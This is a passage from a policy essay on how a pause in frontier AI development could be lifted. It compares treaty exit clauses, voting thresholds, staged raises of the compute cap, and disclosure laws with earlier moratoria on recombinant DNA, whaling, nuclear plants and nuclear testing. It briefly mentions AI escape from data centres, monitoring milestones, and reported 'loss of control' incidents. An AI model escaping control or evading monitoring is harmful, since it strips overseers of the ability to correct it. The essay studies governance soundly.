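Finke would give the signatories five years to agree on conditions for relaxing the pause. A new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society, and the signatories would have to accept them. He expects some governments to worry more than others, and thinks that requiring their agreement would rule out conditions that are too lax or too strict. If they could not agree in time, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end.

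Any signatory could also withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events. Finke derives the four months from how long it takes to build a data centre:

1. A country outside the agreement, previously well behind, obtains enough chips for a training run at the cap and starts building somewhere to put them.
2. The cap is roughly what a single American data centre contributes to a current frontier training run, so the country needs one such building.
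3. The fastest planned construction of a data centre on the largest scale, which draws about a gigawatt of power, takes 12 months. The fastest that anyone has actually completed a frontier data centre is about four months.
4. If a signatory gives notice when construction starts, four months' notice frees it to exceed the cap by the time the outsider can reach it.

The calculation assumes that the signatories notice the construction immediately. If they notice two months late, the outsider can match their largest permitted runs for two months before they are free to go further. Faster construction would have the same effect. So would a lower cap, because a smaller data centre would then be enough. But if governments could reliably track or block the outsider's chips, they would not need such a quick exit. About 28% of the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites have a notice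 period of four months or less, so his figure is short but not unusual.

Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI, partly because he considers the Washington Naval Treaty relatively successful. But any of that treaty's five members could end it after 1936, so it is a precedent only for ruling out withdrawal during a fixed period.

### Consensus, proof and public consent

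Other proposals set the standard for resuming but leave the procedure vague. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a prohibition "not lifted before" there is scientific consensus and public support. Read literally, this makes both conditions necessary but not sufficient. Governments could keep the prohibition after both were met without contradicting the statement.

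Each condition also needs a numerical threshold. In a 2023 survey of researchers at leading AI conferences, 38% saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. If a broad consensus required at least nine in ten researchers to put the chance below 10%, the share of worried researchers would have to fall from 38% to 10%. If two-thirds were enough, it would only have to fall to 33%, and a modest shift in opinion might lift the prohibition.

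Public consent is easier to measure, but the result depends on the question asked. thezvi reports in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* that the organisers' own polling found 64% agreed with the statement and 5% supported the status quo. That polling was about starting a prohibition, so measuring consent to end one would require a new question about a particular plan to resume, and somebody would have to decide which countries to poll.

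PauseAI would wait for both provably safe AI and democratic consensus before work resumes. PauseAI (2024) proposes that an international agency, like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, approve large training runs and model releases. If alignment turned out to be unsolvable, nobody would ever get permission to train a general model more powerful than GPT-4. The agency could approve some larger runs during the pause so that researchers could learn from them. But it would need some assurance of safety before each run, and the runs are partly meant to provide that assurance.

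Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty, the one that would cap training at 10²⁴ FLOP. They suggest several conditions for lifting its restrictions:

- alignment researchers have a record, built up over years, of solving the problems they take on
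- experts agree that the methods for aligning superintelligence work
- strong controls exist on misuse and on the spread of dangerous AI
- a cautious, globally monitored project is in place to do the development

Governments might add requirements on unemployment or the concentration of power. Scher and colleagues think that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially but might not be enough, because nobody knows how hard alignment is. They would therefore prepare for a long halt and let leaders end it early if alignment research went well. They are also unwilling to rely on AI to speed up that research, because early systems might be unable to solve alignment and systems capable of solving it might already be dangerous.

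The first condition that Scher and colleagues set is in tension with their own account of the danger. Researchers could build a record only on models the treaty allows, but Scher and colleagues expect much harder alignment problems to appear at higher levels of capability, where people could not recover from a failure. If they are right, even ten years of success with weak models would be limited evidence about strong ones. Someone who expects the problems to change gradually with capability would find the same record much more persuasive, so the two sides could disagree about whether to resume development even if the research succeeded.

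A safety case could make that disagreement more specific. It is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Barnett and Scher mention safety cases as one way to identify systems that people could run during a moratorium. A developer might argue, for example, that its next model could not escape from a particular data centre, and support each step of the argument with tests. A reviewer could then reject one step without estimating the chance of human extinction. But the developer writes the case and knows the system best, so it may leave out whatever would undermine the argument. A case also covers only one system in one setting, so it is better suited to permitting the next step than to ending a pause altogether.

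### When one side wants to resume and the other doesn't

The United States might want to resume development after five years while China doesn't, or the reverse. If the evidence doesn't settle the matter, the outcome depends on the agreement's default. A sunset clause ends the pause on a set date unless both countries renew it, so the country that wants to resume development prevails by refusing to renew. Under renewal by default, the pause continues unless both countries agree to end it, so the country that wants to keep the pause prevails.

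The Washington naval treaty, formally the *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, renewed itself by default, but any member could stop the renewal alone. Four of the same countries concluded a treaty on Pacific islands alongside it, which ran for ten years and then continued until any of them gave 12 months' notice. Automatic renewal of this kind protects an agreement against neglect, but not against a member determined to leave.

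| Exit rule | Result if one country wants to resume and the other refuses |
|---|---|
| Sunset clause, with renewal by agreement | The pause ends on the set date |
| Renewal by default, with termination by agreement | The pause continues |
| Renewal by default, with termination by either country (Washington treaty) | The pause ends after the notice period |
| No end date, with withdrawal after "extraordinary events" (ABM Treaty) | The country that wants to resume leaves after the notice period |
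| Five years, then an extension by agreement (Finke) | The pause ends after five years, or sooner if a country withdraws |
| No end date, with changes by consensus and surrender of chips on leaving (Scher and colleagues) | The pause continues; a country can leave but can't lawfully take its chips with it |

Under Finke's plan, a government that wants to resume development can reject whatever conditions the new organisation proposes, refuse to extend the agreement and wait for it to lapse. It could then resume without conditions, so it has little reason to accept demanding ones. He suggests that the consent of only some signatories might be enough to move to the next phase, which would stop a single hesitant state from blocking progress. But outvoting one of the two leading countries would achieve little if it refused to continue.

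Scher and colleagues focus almost entirely on making a pause hard to reverse. Amendments need the consensus of an Executive Council whose first members are the United States and China. A country that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips and its advanced chipmaking equipment. If it later tries to build superintelligence, the other members may respond with sabotage or, as a last resort, military force. Scher and colleagues also mention stronger options, such as kill switches that would let each country permanently shut down the other's chips.

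These terms would make the pause hard to abandon, but they would let a single cautious or self-interested member veto ending it. A government that foresaw such a veto might never sign. Members would have to discuss the terms at review conferences every three years, but they would not have to change them.

The more parties whose consent an agreement requires, the more the default matters. Suppose that five states vote on whether to resume, and each independently judges the danger correctly 80% of the time:

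| Votes needed to resume | Chance of resuming when it is safe | Chance of resuming when it is still dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Five of five | 33% | 0.03% |
| Four of five | 74% | 0.7% |
| Three of five | 94% | 5.8% |

Requiring unanimity to resume almost rules out a premature restart, but it also blocks two-thirds of justified restarts. A sunset clause that requires unanimity to renew the pause has the opposite effect. If the danger remains, the pause still lapses 67% of the time because at least one of the five doesn't vote to continue it. Requiring four votes is a reasonable compromise in this example. However, real governments don't judge independently, and no great power is likely to let three smaller countries overrule it on something this important.

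The choice of default therefore depends on whether getting stuck in a pause is worse than abandoning it. A middle option could be to raise the cap by one small step if the parties cannot agree by the deadline, then vote again a year later. Neither country could then get everything it wanted by refusing to negotiate. This would not satisfy a government that believed the next step could be fatal, but it might suit two governments that disagreed less about the danger.

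### Who should judge the evidence

Few of the experts who could judge whether a technical problem has a solution are independent. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers. Many of the people best able to judge a frontier model would therefore have worked for a company that wants to resume, or hope to work for one afterwards. A council could also be biased against resuming if governments filled it with people who had built their careers on warning about AI. Whoever appoints the members would have much of the power over the result.

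Even an honest council would have to make choices that are not scientific. One government might worry most about rogue AI and another about mass unemployment. They might also agree on the size of a risk but disagree about whether to accept it. Finke expects governments to see a binding verdict on such questions as a limit on their sovereignty, which would make them less willing to join. An expert council would be better placed to answer a narrower question, such as whether developers had met OpenAI's proposed milestone for monitoring.

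A regulator could combine expertise with legal authority, but companies could influence it because it would depend on them for information. Hahn warns against building the rules mainly around the preferences of the leading labs, which have the greatest financial and strategic stake in continued development. He notes that Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public only days before it called for the option to pause. Some companies might instead press for a longer pause, since a pause can protect the makers of approved models from competition. A regulator might also be slow to lift the pause if running it were its only job, though less so if it would go on to supervise development afterwards.

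Governments have the authority to accept a risk on behalf of their citizens, and no pause between great powers could last without their consent. They are also the most likely to decide for reasons unrelated to safety. A country that is behind has a reason to prolong the pause if it can use the time to catch up, and the leader has a reason to resume before that happens. A new government may also reject a deal its predecessor signed. Barnett and Scher want a halt that can survive such changes, and say it would have to be stronger than the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

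Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would at first give most of the power to two governments. They argue that a small council can change the rules quickly. Other countries could recommend amendments, but the council would not have to adopt them, even though those countries would share the consequences of a mistake.

It would be safer to separate establishing the facts from deciding what to do. Finke's organisation would propose conditions, and governments would accept or reject them. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, a technical body would test models trained within the limits and use the results to advise on whether to change the thresholds. It could change them itself unless the council vetoed the change. Scher and colleagues say that loosening the thresholds would take consensus, so each member presumably has a veto. A government could still override the technical body's findings,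 but it would have to do so openly if they were published. The draft lets the body's director share detailed information with the public only when this may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. Requiring the body to publish a summary routinely would make political interference easier to see.

### Restarting in stages

The case for restarting in stages is strongest after a long pause, because better chips accumulate while the cap stays in place. PauseAI quotes an estimate that the computing power available for a given price doubles every two and a half years. At that rate, the same money would buy 16 times as much after ten years and 256 times as much after twenty. People call this unused capacity an overhang, and a staged restart releases it gradually. PauseAI would also pause work on better chips, which would shrink the overhang but require much broader restrictions.

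GPT-6 Astra's training probably used about 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, on the rough estimate given earlier, which is 1,300 times a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. If that cap lasted five years and chips became four times as cost-effective in that time, Astra's training budget would then pay for a run about 5,200 times the cap. Tripling the cap at each stage would take eight stages to allow a run of that size. With six months between stages for training and testing, the last increase would come three and a half years after the first. Raising the cap tenfold each time would take four stages and a year and a half, but each new generation of models would be a bigger leap from those already tested.

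Every stage needs its own condition and a rule for what happens if the tests go badly. The regulator can stop the next increase or lower the cap again, but developers will already have trained models at the higher level. To keep the step reversible, developers would have to keep those models secure and not publish the weights until the tests were complete.

Some activities could resume before others. Barnett and Scher expect the range of permitted AI work to widen as people understand the systems better, with specialised tools for biology and medicine allowed from the start. They also ask under what conditions a single secure, monitored project could continue advanced work while everyone else remained under the moratorium. Such a project could test each stage before the cap rose for other developers. Its operator would also have exclusive access to the most capable models and a reason to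 keep the cap low for others.

Bans on research are harder to lift gradually than limits on computation. Scher and colleagues would restrict research into better training methods because it has cut the computation needed for a given capability by about two-thirds each year. Regulators can raise a cap on computation in small steps, but they can't control how much a new discovery will reduce the computation needed, or recall a method once it is published. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven, which is roughly two years of ordinary progress in one step. A cautious restart would therefore raise the cap first, while developers used methods that researchers already understood, and lift the research restrictions last.

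## How earlier moratoria ended or failed to end

Molecular biologists restarted a paused field in stages in the 1970s, and people often cite this as a model for handling new technologies. Governments and treaty bodies have also paused commercial whaling, nuclear power plant construction, nuclear weapons testing and research on dangerous viruses. The virus research pause ended with a new policy, and the testing moratorium collapsed. The pauses on whaling and nuclear plant construction are still in force after 40 years or more.

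### Two research pauses that ended with new rules

By 1973, biologists could join DNA from different organisms and grow the result in bacteria. Some feared that bacteria carrying genes from a tumour virus, for example, might escape and infect people. In July 1974 a committee led by Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, called for an international moratorium, as Russo recalls in *The Scientist*. It asked colleagues to put off experiments that gave bacteria new toxins or antibiotic resistance, and experiments that joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. The halt would last until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them. Nobody had legal power to enforce it and nobody inspected laboratories, so it depended on the goodwill of scientists in a small field.

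The committee also called for an international meeting (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*), which took place from 24 to 27 February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California. Almost everyone there accepted that each experiment needed adequate containment, both physical (such as sealed cabinets) and biological (such as bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory). *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) graded experiments by estimated risk and matched each grade to a level of containment. Most work could go ahead, but a few experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens, remained off limits.

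In June 1976, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued guidelines that were modeled on the rules agreed at Asilomar, according to the encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference*. The NIH relaxed the guidelines over several years as researchers gained experience. The moratorium had turned into graded restrictions in less than two years, and the safest work resumed first. But the people who decided when to resume were largely those who wanted to do the research, and the conference's wider meaning is still controversial, according to the entry.

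The American pause on gain-of-function research, which alters viruses to learn what would make them more contagious or deadly, also ended with new rules. Steenhuysen (2017), in *U.S. lifts funding ban on studies that enhance dangerous germs*, reports that the pause followed safety breaches at federal laboratories that handled anthrax and avian flu. On 17 October 2014 the government stopped funding new experiments of this kind on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. Scientific American's *U.S. Lifts Moratorium on Funding Controversial, High-Risk Virus Research* reports that 21 projects were paused. The government could easily check compliance because it paid for the experiments, but it lacked this control over work that others funded.

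The government said from the start the pause would last until a broad deliberation had produced a new policy. An advisory board on biosecurity led the deliberation, and in December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a framework for deciding which of these experiments to fund. The NIH lifted the pause on 19 December, according to its *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017). BioCentury's *Federal funding ban lifted for pathogen research* (2017) reports that under the framework, an independent panel must first assess a proposal's safety, ethics, benefits and risks.

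CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance* reports that experts welcomed the framework, but that some thought it left important questions open, including how to publish results responsibly. Later criticism was harsher and concerned the secrecy of the reviews. HHS lists three projects reviewed under the framework, two of which the pause had interrupted. It approved those two without a public announcement and kept the reviewers' names and reasoning confidential. In 2019 the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity expert Tom Inglesby objected that the public would bear the risk of an accident but could not see how officials had weighed it.

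The pause could end once the government adopted a policy, and the government adopted one. Because the exit condition didn't require the policy to be open or the experiments to have become safer, the dispute continued after the pause ended. In May 2025, President Trump ordered a new suspension of funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until the government had a stricter policy.

### Whaling: a review without a decision

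The International Whaling Commission, the treaty body that sets catch limits for whales, voted in 1982 to stop commercial whaling from the 1986 season. In *The 'moratorium'*, the commission gives two of the reasons. Scientists knew too little about whale stocks for members to agree on catch limits, and members disagreed about whether whaling was acceptable at all. Better science could resolve only the first problem.

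The whaling moratorium, printed in the International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule*, set all commercial catch limits at zero for 1986 "and thereafter". It required the commission to assess the effects on whale stocks by 1990 and consider other limits. But it did not specify what result would allow whaling to resume, or what would happen if members could not agree.

The commission met in July 1990, when the assessment was due. The International Whaling Commission's *Amendments to the Schedule* (1990) moved the dates in its tables forward a year, and catch limits stayed at zero. Two years later, the commission's scientific committee suggested that minke whales in the Antarctic and the North Atlantic were numerous enough to bear some hunting. The commission rejected this advice, according to EBSCO's *Norway Resumes Whaling in Defiance of International Ban*. It did agree on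 a compromise that might lead to the moratorium being lifted the following April, according to the Los Angeles Times' *World Ban on Whaling to Continue* (1992). In 1994 the commission approved a scientific procedure for setting catch limits but never put it into force, because members could not agree on the accompanying rules, such as those on inspection.

The International Whaling Commission's moratorium is hard to lift because changing a catch limit takes three-quarters of the votes cast. EBSCO's *International Whaling Ban Goes into Effect* records 25 votes for the moratorium, 7 against and 5 abstentions, so it passed with one vote to spare. In 2006, a declaration that the moratorium was no longer necessary passed by 33 votes to 32. A new catch limit would have needed 49 of those 65 votes, so any 17 voting members could have kept the ban in place.

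Countries that wanted to hunt whales found ways around the ban on commercial whaling. Norway had formally objected to the ban, which exempts it under the convention, and resumed commercial whaling in 1993. Iceland left the commission in 1992, rejoined ten years later with a reservation that allows it to hunt, and resumed in 2006. Japan killed whales under permits for scientific research, which the convention allows, then withdrew after failing to get the ban lifted in 2018. According to NOAA Fisheries' *International Whaling Commission*, Japan's research whaling under the convention ended when it left in 2019. It has since hunted commercially in its own waters.

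Norway, Japan and Iceland still hunt whales. WAMC's *Iceland may stop whaling* (2026) gives a Norwegian quota of 1,400 minke whales, a Japanese limit of 412 whales and an Icelandic catch of 80 fin whales so far that year. Kessler's *International Whaling Commission rejects push to revive commercial whaling* (2026) reports that Antigua and Barbuda proposed a resolution at the commission's latest meeting to reopen the way to commercial whaling, but that it was withdrawn on the last day. Iceland's government plans a bill next spring that could permanently end commercial whaling in its waters, according to dpa's *«Bittere Bilanz» in Hobart*.

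Few opponents of whaling would call the continued moratorium a failure. Whale numbers have slowly risen since 1986, and many people now object to killing whales however many there are. But the moratorium began partly because data were missing, and it has stayed in place after that problem was solved. The whaling countries have learned that satisfying the scientists is not enough to end it.

### California: a clear condition that nobody has met

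Unlike the whaling moratorium, California's ban on new nuclear plants has a definite exit condition and a body with the power to declare it met. The state legislature passed the ban in 1976 because the country had no permanent disposal site for its most dangerous nuclear waste. Existing plants were exempt. Compliance has never been in doubt, since the state issues the permits and nobody can build a power station in secret.

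The text, reproduced in LegalFix's *Section 25524.2* (2019), sets out how the ban could end:

1. The California Energy Commission finds that a demonstrated means of permanently disposing of high-level waste exists and that the responsible federal agency has approved it. No disposal site has to be available yet.
2. The commission reports its finding to the legislature. Either house can reject the finding by majority vote within 100 legislative days.
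3. If a house does so, the commission must examine the question again.
4. If the commission reaches the same conclusion, it can start approving plants after another 100 legislative days, unless both houses pass a law to stop it.

A single house can therefore delay the end of the ban but not block it. A neighbouring section of the law sets a separate condition on reprocessing spent fuel.

In January 1978 the California Energy Commission found that the conditions had not been met, and three utilities asked it to reconsider. The commission refused, and Ryan (1978) sent its reply to federal regulators in *California Energy Commission Order Denying Petition*. The commission said that its finding was not final and that it would keep watching for new evidence. It expected significant developments soon and listed several federal projects, including an experimental waste facility, that might lead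 it to change the finding.

California is still waiting for the finding that would lift its ban on new nuclear plants. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric challenged the ban, but the U.S. Supreme Court upheld it in *PG & E v. State Energy Comm'n* (1983) because California's stated purpose was economic. Only the federal government may regulate nuclear safety, but states may decide whether a plant makes economic sense, and a plant with no place for its waste has costs that nobody can calculate. *AB 2647* (California Senate Committee on Energy, Utilities and Communications, 2026) confirms that the state's energy commission has never found that an acceptable disposal technology exists. The federal government was supposed to start collecting spent fuel by 1998. Congress chose a site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, but the programme has had persistent legal, technical and managerial problems.

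The utilities could not meet the condition themselves, and the federal government had little reason to finish a waste site just so California could build reactors. The ban also discouraged people from studying whether to keep it. State assembly member Lisa Calderon complains that state agencies left new nuclear power out of their 2021 modelling of clean electricity because of the ban.

Calderon's original bill would have exempted advanced reactors from California's nuclear moratorium, according to the American Nuclear Society's *California bill looks to craft advanced nuclear exception to moratorium*. The version Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 orders a study instead. In Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs legislation to accelerate California’s fusion industry* (2026), Calderon says it will give the state the information "to make a new choice". The final text,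 in GovBuddy's *AB 2647* (2026), gives the Energy Commission until 1 January 2028 to assess nuclear power and recommend changes to state law, including the moratorium. It also lets state agencies evaluate nuclear power while the moratorium remains.

Other states have repealed or changed similar bans without waiting for a waste site. The American Nuclear Society counts at least five. New Jersey joined them in April 2026, when it replaced a waste condition from the 1970s with a requirement to use modern storage. Fox 5 NY's *NJ lifts 50-year block on new nuclear power plants* quotes lawmakers who called the old standard "an obsolete and artificial barrier". A legislature can always end its own ban by dropping the original test, which may be sensible or dangerous depending on whether the test was a good one.

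### The nuclear test moratorium

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958 without agreeing on how to verify compliance. Radioactive fallout had alarmed the public, and in August experts meeting in Geneva judged that a system for detecting tests was feasible. The next day, President Eisenhower announced that the United States would suspend testing from 31 October and invited the Soviet Union to negotiate a ban, as Time recounts. The United States used the ten weeks before the deadline to complete as much of its testing programme as possible. The Soviet Union tested for a few days after the deadline and then stopped too.

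The governments hoped that a treaty would replace the moratorium, but they named no other condition for ending it and appointed nobody to judge compliance. Eisenhower first offered a one-year suspension. At the end of 1959 he said the United States was free to resume nuclear testing but would give notice before it did. From then on, the moratorium lasted only as long as each government chose to observe it.

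The negotiators could not agree on inspections. ADST (2016), which compiles American diplomats' recollections, says that the Soviet Union would accept only a ban without verification, while the United States and Britain insisted on verification. Underground testing was the hardest problem because instruments abroad could not reliably tell a small explosion from an earthquake. Bowdoin College's account says the Soviet government feared that inspectors would discover how far it had exaggerated its nuclear strength.

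Project Syndicate describes the moratorium as fragile from the beginning because people in the weapons programmes wanted to resume testing. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, note that both Eisenhower and his successor, John F. Kennedy, were under pressure to end it. By July 1961, Americans favoured testing by two to one, according to a Gallup poll cited in the JFK Library's *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. France, which had never joined the moratorium, had by then tested its first bombs.

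The Soviet Union announced at the end of August 1961 that it would resume nuclear testing, and began the next day. It carried out 31 tests in three months, including the largest explosion ever made, which it could hardly have done without long preparation. Kennedy ordered underground tests within days, but the United States did not test in the atmosphere again until 25 April 1962, almost eight months after the first Soviet test. The moratorium had no notice period and no inspectors, so the side that had prepared gained a head start.

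The narrower treaty that followed in 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance, but still allowed underground tests. According to Time's chronology of the talks, the United States had proposed in February 1960 to start with a ban on atmospheric tests, and the Soviet Union had refused. The broader moratorium would have restricted more testing if it had held, but the treaty didn't depend on the inspections that negotiators had failed to agree on.

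### Why some pauses ended and others did not

| Moratorium | Stated exit condition | Who could declare it met | How anyone checked compliance | What happened if nobody acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–1976 | Hazards assessed or containable | The scientists, then the NIH | Informally, among colleagues | It continued while scientists cooperated |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014–2017 | A new federal policy | The federal government | Control of grants | It continued |
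| Commercial whaling, 1986 to now | None, only a reassessment by 1990 | Three-quarters of the commission members voting | Mainly members' own catch reports | It continued |
| New nuclear plants in California, 1976 to now | An approved means of permanent waste disposal | The state's Energy Commission, subject to the legislature | Permits | It continued |
| Nuclear tests, 1958–1961 | None, only hope of a treaty | Nobody | Each country's own instruments | It lasted until one country resumed |

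Four of the five pauses were set to continue by default, but only two of those four are still in force, so the default alone can't explain why they lasted. It matters more who could meet the conditions for ending the pause. The biologists who wanted to resume their experiments could write the containment rules themselves, and the federal government, which imposed the gain-of-function pause, could end it by adopting a policy. In California, the companies that wanted to build nuclear plants had to wait for a waste programme they didn't control, while the whaling countries needed votes from governments that opposed whaling.

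A condition for ending a moratorium may be too easy if the interested parties can meet it alone. If AI companies could end a pause by publishing a safety policy, they could probably do it in a month, and the gain-of-function case suggests that the argument about danger would continue afterwards. PauseAI's condition, provably safe AI, may be too hard. Like California's waste condition, it is definite enough to sound achievable but may stay out of reach for decades. OpenAI's proposed milestone for monitoring falls between the two, because developers could work towards it themselves without also judging whether they had met it.

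California also shows the limits of naming an adjudicator. The Energy Commission has a clear question to decide and has given the same answer since 1978. It could not change the question when circumstances changed, and the legislature had no deadline for reconsidering the ban. A scheduled review would help only if it had to end in a decision. The whaling commission had a deadline for its assessment but did not have to set new limits afterwards.

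The Asilomar rules may be a more useful precedent for AI than the moratorium that preceded them. They replaced a single decision about whether to resume research with separate decisions about which precautions each kind of experiment needed. Anthropic loosely modelled its AI safety levels on laboratory biosafety levels, which belong to the same tradition. Graded rules are also easier to correct, because regulators can move one kind of work to a different grade without reopening the whole dispute. But they work only if people can estimate the risk before doing the work, which is often hard with a new AI model.

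### Limits of the comparison with AI

The most obvious difference between Berg's moratorium and an AI pause is money. Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* argues that scientific rivals may be able to restrain themselves but that commercial rivals rarely do. When Berg's committee asked for a halt in 1974, the biotechnology industry barely existed, and Genentech, one of its first companies, didn't open until 1976. The biologists who stopped lost time and perhaps a discovery, whereas an AI company that stops could lose customers and investors to a rival within months. Through its grants, the NIH also had leverage over biologists that no agency has over privately financed companies.

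Whaling was also a business, but it was shrinking. WAMC puts Japan's consumption of whale meat at about 200,000 tons a year in the 1960s and about 5,000 now. A ban is easier to keep when demand for the product is falling, and nobody expects demand for AI to fall like that. The two bans that have lasted longest may therefore be weak evidence of how long an AI pause would hold.

Frontier AI models also change substantially within a year, so a review as slow as those in earlier moratoria might produce rules for systems that are already obsolete. The gain-of-function pause took a little over three years to produce a policy, and the whaling commission gave itself eight years from its vote to complete an assessment. A slow review would matter less if AI development had really stopped everywhere, but the pause would then have to survive political pressure until the review was finished.

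The test moratorium is the closest parallel to an AI pause in that great powers were competing for military advantage and feared each other's secret work. But a training run is much easier to hide than a nuclear explosion, which leaves traces that other countries can detect. Nuclear weapons also didn't help design their successors, so three years without tests didn't leave behind a tool that could speed up the next round of development.

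Five cases can't show how often moratoria get stuck or collapse, especially when they were chosen because they ended so differently. They also differ in too many ways for any single feature to explain the results. The two research pauses had achievable conditions, but they also covered small fields whose members and funders mostly wanted the work to continue. Support for resuming may have led to the achievable conditions. If so, a well-drafted exit clause would do much less to help end an AI pause that powerful people wanted to keep.

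## What developers would disclose, and to whom

When American officials approved the two virus projects that their pause had interrupted, they kept the reviewers' reasoning confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether the restart was sound. An AI pause would raise the same problem at every stage, because AI companies hold nearly all the evidence needed to judge whether development is dangerous, whether it has stopped, and whether it is safe to resume.

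It makes more sense for developers to tell each audience what it needs to make its own decision than to publish everything, because a full account of how they built a model would help others build one too. The audiences are the public, regulators, embedded evaluators, rival developers and foreign governments.

### What each decision needs

A regulator who has to start a pause needs information about models that don't exist yet or that nobody outside the company has seen. The regulator must see the plans for a training run before it begins if the trigger is an amount of computation, and the scores of unreleased models if the trigger is a measure of capability, such as perplexity. Scores from older models can be misleading. Anthropic reported in its documentation for Haiku 5.5 that its progress had sped up by a factor of 1.7. METR put the figure higher, at 1.9, because it included newer models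 that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

During a pause, the most useful disclosure is a record of how each company uses its chips. Incident reports matter too, because existing models stay in use. Rival developers mainly need to know whether the others have stopped, which takes very little information.

Coordinated pausing, as Alaga and Schuett describe it, would require rivals to share more. If one company's model failed a test, the others would need details of its design and training, which companies guard closely, to tell whether their own models resembled it. A shared auditor could compare two models without showing either company the other's design, but both would have to show the auditor their designs.

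Lifting a pause depends mostly on safety evidence, meaning the tests, their results (including failures), and the argument that people can control the next system. The public would bear much of the risk of a mistake, so it has a strong claim to see that argument, even if some of the supporting data stay confidential.

The table gives a rough division on these lines.

| What developers disclose | Decision that depends on it most | Who needs the detail | What could go to everyone else |
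|---|---|---|---|
| Training plans | Starting | Regulator | Whether a planned run would exceed the limit |
| Capability measures, including those of unreleased models | Starting | Regulator and embedded evaluators | The scores, without the methods behind them |
| Computing use | Continuing | Regulator and embedded evaluators; foreign governments under a treaty | Whether the company has stopped |
| Incidents | Starting and continuing | Regulator, evaluators and developers of similar models | A prompt summary |
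| Safety evidence | Lifting | Evaluators and whoever makes the decision | The full argument, with every omission marked |

Foreign governments are the most difficult audience. A government that suspects another of secretly training models cares more about chips and their locations than about safety tests, and it will want inspection as well as disclosure. Capability scores would also show who was ahead and by how much, which the leader might prefer to hide. Incident reports are easier to share because both sides gain from an early warning, and the new hotline between Washington and Beijing covers incidents.

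### What the law already requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, has applied since January 2026 to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of its duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. A large developer must:

- publish a framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and follow it
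- publish a report with each new frontier model, summarising its risk assessments and the part that outside evaluators played in them
- send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule
- report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury

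The company may remove trade secrets and security-sensitive material from what it publishes. It must then describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the complete version for five years.

The summaries about internal use are the most relevant to a pause because they can cover models that customers never see. They go to the state, are exempt from public records requests, and need not describe the next training run. Three months between summaries is also a long time in this industry. If progress is now twice as fast as it was, three months bring as much progress as six months did before.

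New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As amended, it closely follows the California law but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version the legislature first passed would have barred a company from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that prohibition, the part of the bill most like a pause.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring advance notice. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP carries systemic risk. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will. It must also test the model for systemic risks, report serious incidents and give the Commission's AI Office technical documentation on request. The public receives a summary of the training data. The Commission can evaluate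 a model itself, using independent experts, and can order the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. These powers apply to the European market, so a developer could lose the right to sell a model in Europe while continuing to train its successor elsewhere.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. Their executives pledged to monitor what the companies' systems can do and whether those systems follow human intentions. They also promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledges don't require the companies to act on what the evaluator finds.

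Neither the state laws nor the AI Act specifies a capability level at which training must stop or the conditions under which it could resume. SB 53 could require a pause indirectly, since a firm promise to pause in a developer's framework would be enforceable until the company revised the framework. But most companies have avoided such promises, and they can choose which ones to put in the legally binding document. thezvi notes that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its scaling policy. A pledge that appeared only in the scaling policy would presumably be harder for the state to enforce.

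Incident reports would help start a pause only if they were prompt and covered near-misses. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the attack on Hugging Face one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. No court has tested that claim yet. If it is right, a regulator who had seen the incidents as they accumulated would have had a much stronger case for stopping work than one who first learned of them from a single attack.

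### The promise of employee-like access

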